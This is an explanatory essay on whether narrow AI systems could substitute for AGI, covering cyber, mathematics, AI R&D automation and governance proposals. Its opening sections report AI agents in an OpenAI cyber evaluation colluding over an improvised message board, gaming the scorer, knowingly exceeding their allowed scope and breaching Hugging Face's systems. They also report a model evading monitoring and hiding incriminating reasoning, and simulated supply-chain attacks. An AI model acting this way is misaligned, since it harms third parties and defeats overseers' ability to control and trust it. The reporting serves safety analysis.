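OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent received a program to attack and a flaw to use, and had to retrieve a hidden string of text to prove it had succeeded. The instructions allowed only that flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber requests, but it tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

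Three investigators then spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in an internal service meant for installing software. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

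Many of the agents were given tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems, obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect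 it to its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the same internal service as a message board, and the responders advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access. The company fixed what it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

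### Why the agents did it

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test by finding its solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the text. So hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some hoped that data at Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted the text and received full marks.

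Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues judged that about 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records, but say that the two motives were often hard to separate. These percentages are rough. AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the analysis. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully and could not rule out that the model misled them.

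There is better evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, because many said so in their reasoning. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One declined to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be manipulative. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

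Nothing in these records suggests that the agents wanted to harm anyone. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents also don't seem to have wanted power for its own sake, although some sought access and tools that might be useful later. Some sacrificed their own chances of passing to run experiments that might help the others. The case for AGI alignment has always depended on systems competently pursuing the wrong goal, not on malice. Hundreds of agents did this when they attacked a company to pass a test.

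### Misalignment and faulty tests

OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to impossible tasks, long running times and messages between agents. The test was faulty. Without impossible tasks, far fewer agents would have had a reason to cheat, and with better isolation they could not have reached Hugging Face. But the agents' misalignment explains how they responded to these faults, because an aligned agent would have reported that its task was impossible.

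OpenAI's findings cast some doubt on calling the attack an outlier. The behaviour had appeared in training two months earlier, in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. Agents later used the message board to help them reach the internet. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read, and it was rewarded for finding a way to copy the original. Cheating, probing of off-limits systems and serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common in training runs that contributed to the research model. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, but they note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

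During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents also used an account on another company's storage service without permission as a staging area, and took over a security-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. They compromised more of OpenAI's own research systems too, and this continued until at least 19 July.

Astra has also behaved badly in simulations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes cases in which Astra used a credential to read workplace messages or bypassed a safeguard on live software. OpenAI's monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. When AISI placed Astra among simulated open-source maintainers, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

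| Event in 2026 | Most likely category | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages and reach the internet during training, from May | Misalignment that training rewarded, often after faulty tasks | How much this contributed to the July attack |
| Agents gain control of internal OpenAI systems, from June | Misalignment, with weak security | What they would have done with longer access |
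| Agents attack Hugging Face and use other companies' systems, July | Misalignment, with a faulty test and weak isolation | Whether some agents took messages from others as legitimate instructions |
| Astra exceeds its permissions in simulated office and software work | Misalignment, with no real victim | How often it would happen in ordinary use |

None of these events was misuse, since no person asked for the harmful actions. But in AISI's network simulations, the models attacked because testers told them to, which is the behaviour a criminal would want.

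After the July attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also paused some training of its leading models, including Astra, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September, it was still delaying some smaller experiments.

### What alignment training changed

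If premise 3 were right, alignment training should have made little difference to this behaviour. OpenAI tested this by giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where they could attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several changes to Astra's training, including more careful grading. The models also differ in other ways, so the test can't isolate the effect of any one change. But both faced the same faulty tasks, so the difference must have come from the models.

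Astra attempted supply-chain attacks in AISI's test, so the problem isn't solved. Socket accepts that Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but points out that this doesn't show it will stay within its permissions in every environment. Astra is also better at hacking, and a better-aligned model can still do more harm if its remaining failures succeed more often.

Astra is also harder to supervise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to, though OpenAI has not found that it does so on its own initiative. OpenAI relies on this written reasoning to detect misaligned actions, and says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Better training could therefore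 look more successful than it was if the model also became better at hiding its actions.

In OpenAI's experiments, using the normal ChatGPT software and instructions also made models over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems. Although a funder could reasonably classify these measures as security engineering instead of alignment research, training models to stay within their permissions and checking that they do are also central problems in aligning more capable systems. Alignment failures in systems whose status as AGI people deny or dispute have now harmed a real company, so premise 3 is wrong about general-purpose agents.

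Transformer's claim that loss of control depends on AGI may still be true of permanent loss, since OpenAI lost control only temporarily. The company took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to connect the attack to its own agents, but could then shut the models down. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

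### Stopping people who want to attack

Developers train models to refuse requests for attacks in order to limit deliberate misuse. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%.

That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would work about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones, and OpenAI can ban the accounts of people who keep trying. Even so, refusal training can't be the only defence. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers to detect dangerous requests, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and initially restricts Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

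These defences apply only to models that a company controls. OpenAI expects criminals to start attacking companies with groups of cooperating agents soon. AISI recommends ordinary precautions, such as installing security updates, restricting access and keeping detailed logs, and advises defenders to use AI to find flaws first. These precautions work against both criminals and misaligned agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face first got in with credentials that people had left on the public internet, which a human attacker could also have used.

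## Mathematics and AI research, where narrow systems may not stay narrow

The AI systems that made hacking a pressing concern in 2026 were general-purpose models, so perhaps none of the most powerful systems of the next few years will be narrow. Mathematics once looked like a good field for a specialised system because a computer can check formal proofs mechanically, which lets developers train a system on proofs and catch every mistake. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced a specialised system called AlphaProof and said that existing AI still struggled with general maths problems because of weak reasoning and a lack of training data.

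### How AlphaProof searched for proofs

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language with strict rules for every step of an argument. Lean checks the finished proof, so one that passes has no gaps. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a search that works like this:

1. AlphaProof receives a statement to prove, and Lean lists what it may assume and what it still has to show.
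2. A neural network suggests possible next moves and estimates how many more moves the proof will need.
3. Lean tries each move. A valid one produces a new position, and an invalid one fails.
4. The search builds a tree of positions and concentrates on the most promising branches. If a move splits the problem into parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them.
5. The search stops when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

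The network learned mostly by trial and error. It lost one point for each move, which taught it to prefer short proofs. Few problems existed in Lean, so the researchers used a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to translate about a million ordinary problems into around 80 million formal ones. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on many variations before returning to the original.

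The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the world's best school students. In 2024, experts translated five of them into Lean by hand. Some required finding an answer as well as proving it, so Gemini proposed hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It took two to three days on each, far longer than contestants get. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the remaining problem, on geometry. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

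AlphaProof's performance varied widely even within competition maths. With the largest computing budget, it solved 76% of past olympiad problems in number theory but only 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. It also needed a lot of computing. Its success rate on past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, rose from 33% to 58% when the computing budget increased from two minutes on one chip to the equivalent of 500 days. Hubert and colleagues add that these problems use a fixed stock of known concepts, whereas research mathematicians also have to invent new ones.

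### General-purpose models catch up

In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six olympiad problems. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. The result doesn't show that broad training was enough by itself, because Google had given its model extra training on mathematical reasoning, but neither company needed a system that could only do maths.

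A later, harder test is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved about 98% of a corrected version. These problems have definite answers that a computer can check, which makes them easier to mark than most research.

Open problems are a better test of research ability because nobody can look up the solution. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, and noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In May, an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported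 results on ten more long-standing problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists the fields of Astra's results, which range from high-dimensional geometry to the mathematics behind some forms of encryption.

OpenAI said that finding the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to a statement thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) reads the figure as $2,000 for each problem, and points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success. If the model failed on nine problems for every one it solved, the true cost per solution would be ten times as high, which would still be much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

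In September OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI says that results without them could contain errors, so the number of correct new theorems is not yet known.

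Checking the manuscripts may take longer than writing them did. If an expert needed two weeks for each, all 722 would take almost 28 years of work. Lean removes much of this burden, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Mathematicians also have to decide which results matter. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, worries that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas, because a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. That would be a structural harm in the sense used earlier, because the models would be working as intended.

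AI may already be changing mathematics irreversibly, but the systems responsible are no longer narrow. The effect on the rest of life depends on how often unsolved mathematics delays progress in medicine or engineering. A new theorem does little to shorten a drug trial, for example.

### Why breadth can help, and where specialists still lead

One argument for specialised systems is that, with equal data and computing, a collection of specialists should beat one general model, because each specialist can be smaller and faster and uses no capacity on irrelevant skills. The weak point is the assumption of equal data. A general-purpose model learns from every field at once, and much of what it learns in one field is useful in another. For example, writing a proof and writing a program both require keeping track of many conditions and noticing when one fails.

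AlphaProof depended on this. Only about 300,000 examples of human proof steps were available in Lean, so its developers first trained the network on a much larger body of code and mathematical text. They then relied on Gemini for training problems and candidate answers.

Cost also favours general-purpose models. If a specialised system costs $20 million to develop and a general one costs $1 billion, the general model is cheaper once it can replace more than 50 specialised systems. Its developer can also sell it to millions of people who would never commission a specialised system. Hubert and colleagues say that the training AlphaProof needed is probably beyond the reach of most academic groups.

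Breadth helps less when a field has plenty of its own data and that data looks nothing like text. In weather forecasting, for example, a language model's knowledge of history or programming is little help in predicting temperatures and pressures across a grid. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind trained on decades of weather records, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and in 2023 it beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own machine-learned model alongside its conventional one in February 2025.

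Specialised models also still appear to be best at predicting protein structures, for similar reasons, although general-purpose models have started to design proteins. But even where a specialised model is best at its task, people may mostly use it through a general-purpose agent, as with the biological tools described earlier.

### A narrow system whose product is general

AI research is an unusual task for a narrow system because the research produces more AI. A system that could only improve how other models learn would be narrow, but if it found a much better training method, a company could use that method to build AGI.

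No such pure specialist exists yet, but Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, comes fairly close. It uses Gemini to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds the next round from the highest-scoring versions. Gemini is a general model, but AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a computer can score the answer.

Google DeepMind reported several gains from AlphaEvolve, based on its own measurements. The system sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. In pure mathematics, it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

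The first figure again shows a bottleneck. If speeding up a calculation by 23% saves only 1% of training time, that calculation took up about 5% of the total, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. Gains of this kind can also run out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of a program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, where the efficiency can at most double. They expect AI to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

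AlphaEvolve therefore shows that AI can help build AI, but not that it can find a method that makes models much more general. Researchers can't score a new training method quickly and automatically, because they may have to train a large model to find out whether it works.

### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI identifies a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with nobody involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from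 a brief instruction while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these ratings on internal messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI judge AI's work is risky. If the AI rates its own contribution generously, the index could be too high.

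OpenAI uses a different milestone. On 6 September it said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and a person reportedly had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed. The two announcements aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic reports a share of all its R&D work and OpenAI reports the kind of task its system can do.

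Neither measure shows how much faster research has become. Suppose Anthropic's 26% is a share of working time. If that work took no time and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

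Direct estimates of the speed-up differ. Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview estimated that it made them roughly four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and gives a low-confidence guess that the model has the same effect as staff working about 1.55 times as fast. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, based on Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

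Anthropic was more cautious. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is compatible with Kwa's estimate. If half the time in a project is spent waiting for experiments to run, people who do the rest twice as fast will finish the project only 1.33 times as fast.

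Outsiders can't check these claims very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

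### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

AI that speeds up research once is useful, but it would matter much more if faster research led to better AI, which made research faster again, and so on. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up without more outside inputs, such as researchers or computing power for training.

Their model depends on three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. An algorithm is better if it reaches the same capability with less computing. Progress accelerates by itself if

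(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index. They take the return to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, each 0.065-point gain must then raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per full point.

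To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers almost no benefit at the start of this period. The table applies their method to several proposed speed-ups.

| Assumed speed-up over 16 points | Average gain in research per point |
|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 2.8% |
| 2 times | 4.4% |
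| 4 times | 9% |
| 9.4 times | 15% |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and even that figure falls well short of 15%. Research effort should rise less than researchers' productivity, because research needs computing power as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback is getting stronger. However, an average over 16 points could hide a larger gain from the latest few.

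The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. With that estimate and everything else the same, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. A fourfold speed-up would then be enough, but a twofold one would not. So the answer depends heavily on two numbers that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

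Computing power is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. An AI researcher with thousands of ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them on. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that a feedback loop doesn't by itself determine how fast anything grows, and that more research output need not produce better systems.

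### From narrow progress to AGI

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the economy, and the acceleration needs only the first kind. AI could therefore improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and other tasks that a computer can check, while improving slowly at work that is hard to score. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

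In that case, an AI that was superhuman at optimising AI might never produce AGI. It might make existing models cheaper to run without improving their judgement, or it might lack the data that broader skills require. But Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress could spread. While trying to raise a benchmark score, a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. Such an algorithm would be useful for almost every task, including tasks the narrow system could not do itself.

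Helping to build AGI is the most direct way for a narrow system to matter as much as AGI. This would support premise 1, because the system's impact would include everything the resulting AGI did, and premise 2, because the system would come before AGI. But it would undermine premise 3, because the main risk from such a system is the AGI it helps to build. People who expect this path to work therefore have a reason to do more AGI alignment research, and to do it sooner.

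Timing matters because AI may not speed up all research equally. Suppose that, at today's pace, AGI needs six more years of research and aligning it needs five, so alignment would be ready a year early. If AI made capability research three times as fast but alignment research only twice as fast, AGI would arrive in two years, six months before alignment was ready. An extra year of alignment work before the speed-up would close that gap. These numbers are invented, but unequal speed-ups are plausible because a program's speed is easier to test automatically than whether a model is honest or has only learned to look honest. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track whether automation helps capabilities more than safety, and whether human oversight keeps up.

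According to early data from Anthropic, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI R&D in one week in July 2026, and about 12% of the portion used for research that AI carried out itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that the company calls these figures conservative, because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. The higher share in AI-run research is mildly encouraging, but shares of computing power don't show how quickly safety or capability research is advancing.

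Oversight is already mostly automatic. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. A monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the monitors missed. An error by an agent that helps train the next model could affect that model, so the company has to align its research agents as well as what they build.

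Even if all this is true, there is a reasonable argument for postponing alignment work that AI will soon do quickly, since a capable AI researcher might do in a month what alignment researchers now do in a year. The argument doesn't apply to work on how to tell whether an AI's research is sound, because people will need to be able to judge this before they can rely on an AI to solve alignment.

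## Proposals to build narrow systems instead of AGI

People who argue for moving effort away from AGI alignment assume that companies will keep trying to build AGI. Others who are equally impressed by narrow systems think companies should stop trying, at least for now, because specialised tools could deliver most of AGI's benefits with much less danger. This would work only if narrow systems can deliver those benefits and the world can stick to narrow systems once it has decided to.

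### General ability from limited services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. He proposed a model called comprehensive AI services. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, and has nothing left to pursue once it finishes. In his model, AI becomes broadly capable in roughly this way:

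1. Developers use AI to automate parts of their own research.
2. Automated research makes new services faster and cheaper to create.
3. Creating services becomes a service too. People say what they want done, and AI builds a tool for it, using what it has learned about the things people approve of.
4. The services eventually cover nearly every task people want done, at a level beyond human ability.

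No single system has to rewrite itself or hold long-term goals for this to happen. Agents are one product that customers might order, but progress doesn't depend on them. Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe service that could become superhuman. A good translator needs to know a lot about the world, but that knowledge doesn't give it goals beyond translating the text.

Drexler also thinks developers can easily prevent collusion between systems that answer questions. Collusion is less likely if the systems differ in what they know, compete to find one another's mistakes and keep no memory of earlier exchanges. The agents that attacked Hugging Face met few of these conditions, since most were copies of one model and shared a message board. The attack shows how quickly separate systems can start to cooperate when their developer leaves them a way to communicate, but it doesn't refute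 Drexler's claim.

His report warns that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. When he revisited it after the release of GPT-4, he wrote that he had assumed agents were important and meant his framework to add to concern about them, not replace it. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this weakened his argument that a general system would be too complex to be attractive, and he now thought people would probably build general agents.

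### One task or all of them

How much a set of services is worth depends on how complete it is. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy whose tasks are "weak links", meaning that it needs all of them and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Their draft of March 2026 is preliminary, and they warn that its numbers may change. In its simplest form, the model gives total output Y as

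Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Tasks are weak links when σ is below 1. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

If σ is ½, for example, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Suppose an economy has ten tasks, each with an output of 10, so that total output is 1. The table shows how total output changes as AI makes the output of more tasks unlimited.

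| Tasks with unlimited output | Total output if workers stay where they are | Total output if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Five | 2 | 4 |
| Nine | 10 | 100 |
| All ten | Unlimited | Unlimited |

One perfect service adds 11% if nobody changes jobs, the same gain as from making the protein step instant in the drug project. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so by this reasoning an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

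Historical estimates support the same conclusion. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023, even if machines had improved as fast as they did. The estimate relies on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify the tasks businesses had automated each year.

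In their simulations of the future, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when AI has taken over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts a much earlier takeoff, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones presented in a talk, partly because the blogger expects automation to happen earlier.

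A set of services that covered all ten tasks would itself meet the definition of AGI, so it couldn't be a narrow replacement for AGI. Drexler accepts this and describes comprehensive services as a form of general intelligence, though his system, unlike the usual picture of AGI, has no central agent. A set that covered nine tasks and left the tenth to people would be narrower, and it would still make the economy in the table at least ten times as productive. Many people would be happy with that, but it is much less than AGI enthusiasts promise.

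Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links slow AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward, because damage to a single link can do great harm. His example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering and helps someone hack the financial system. With only narrow tools, people might therefore face some of the worst kinds of misuse before they get most of the benefits.

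### The case for stopping short of AGI

The German writer Karl von Wendt argues that humanity can have a wonderful future even if nobody solves alignment. He concedes that a self-improving AGI would be more capable than any collection of narrow systems, but he thinks people could not control it, so its expected value becomes hugely negative beyond a certain level of ability. In his view, narrow systems could together pass that level without the same danger. AlphaFold, for example, doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so he sees no reason for it to seek power or protect itself. To control a narrow system, society has to control the people who use it, which he considers difficult but probably possible.

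He compares narrow AI to earlier technology. Cars can't fly and aeroplanes are no use for a trip to the supermarket, yet a world full of specialised machines would amaze someone from the 17th century. He recognises that narrow AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or run a dictatorship, and that many interacting systems might together start to behave like an AGI.

Readers objected that von Wendt had not addressed how anyone could stop every company, government and individual from building AGI for the next century or two. One thought suppression would delay AGI by less than ten years. Von Wendt replied that he would gladly take a delay, and that his essay was about whether people need AGI, not how easy it would be to prevent. The same reader pointed out that a country can build narrow AI or prevent AGI without doing the other. Narrow tools could even make prevention harder,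 because they spread skills and components that someone could use in a general agent.

### What two proposals would allow

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, says more about how to prevent AGI, which he defines as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence (skill at cognitive tasks). He considers systems that have all three to a high degree the most dangerous. "Tool AI" is AI that lacks at least one of them or that people can reliably control. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a very knowledgeable model that only answers questions is general but passive. He doesn't claim that tools are automatically safe, and compares tool AI to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

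His main rules are these:

- Governments would cap the computing behind any AI output at 10²⁷ calculations in total, which was more than any model had used when he wrote, and the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ calculations a second.
- Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. A developer who could show that a system was weak, narrow, passive or otherwise controllable would face only ordinary liability.
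- The most capable systems would need a licence, and their developers would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety before building them.

The caps are mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre admits that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent AGI, so he relies on liability and licensing for that.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, propose much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller runs would not.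 Training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

The draft also restricts research into better general-purpose models and better AI chips. It encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The coalition could waive the computing limits for activities it considers safe, and people could keep using existing models under monitoring.

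| System | Tool AI proposal | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | Allowed with ordinary liability | Allowed without approval |
| ESM3, small open version | Allowed, perhaps with extra scrutiny because of its use in biology | Allowed without approval |
| ESM3, largest version | As above | New training banned unless the coalition grants an exemption |
| Self-driving car | Allowed under existing rules for cars | Allowed, with an exemption possible for large training runs |
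| Very capable general model that only answers questions | Allowed below the cap, with careful management | New training banned above 10²⁴ calculations |
| Very capable general agent | Strict liability and licensing, and banned above the cap | New training banned above 10²⁴ calculations |

The ESM3 rows show that computing power is a poor measure of both narrowness and danger. If ESM3's disputed training figure is for the largest version, the draft treaty would ban a protein model for exceeding the limit by 7%. The small open version probably used too little computing to need approval. Computing limits make sense in a treaty against superintelligence, but they would do little about the misuse of biological tools. Aguirre allows for this problem, saying that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

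Allowing people to keep using existing models has also become riskier. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer simply by running. They warned that once models were that capable, a treaty would also have to control how people use them, which would require more intrusive inspections. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

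### General but not an agent

Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, has proposed another alternative to AGI agents, called Scientist AI. One part of the system would develop theories to explain data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, stating how probable each answer is. The system would not choose actions or pursue goals. Scientists could use it to interpret experiments. Developers could ask it how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

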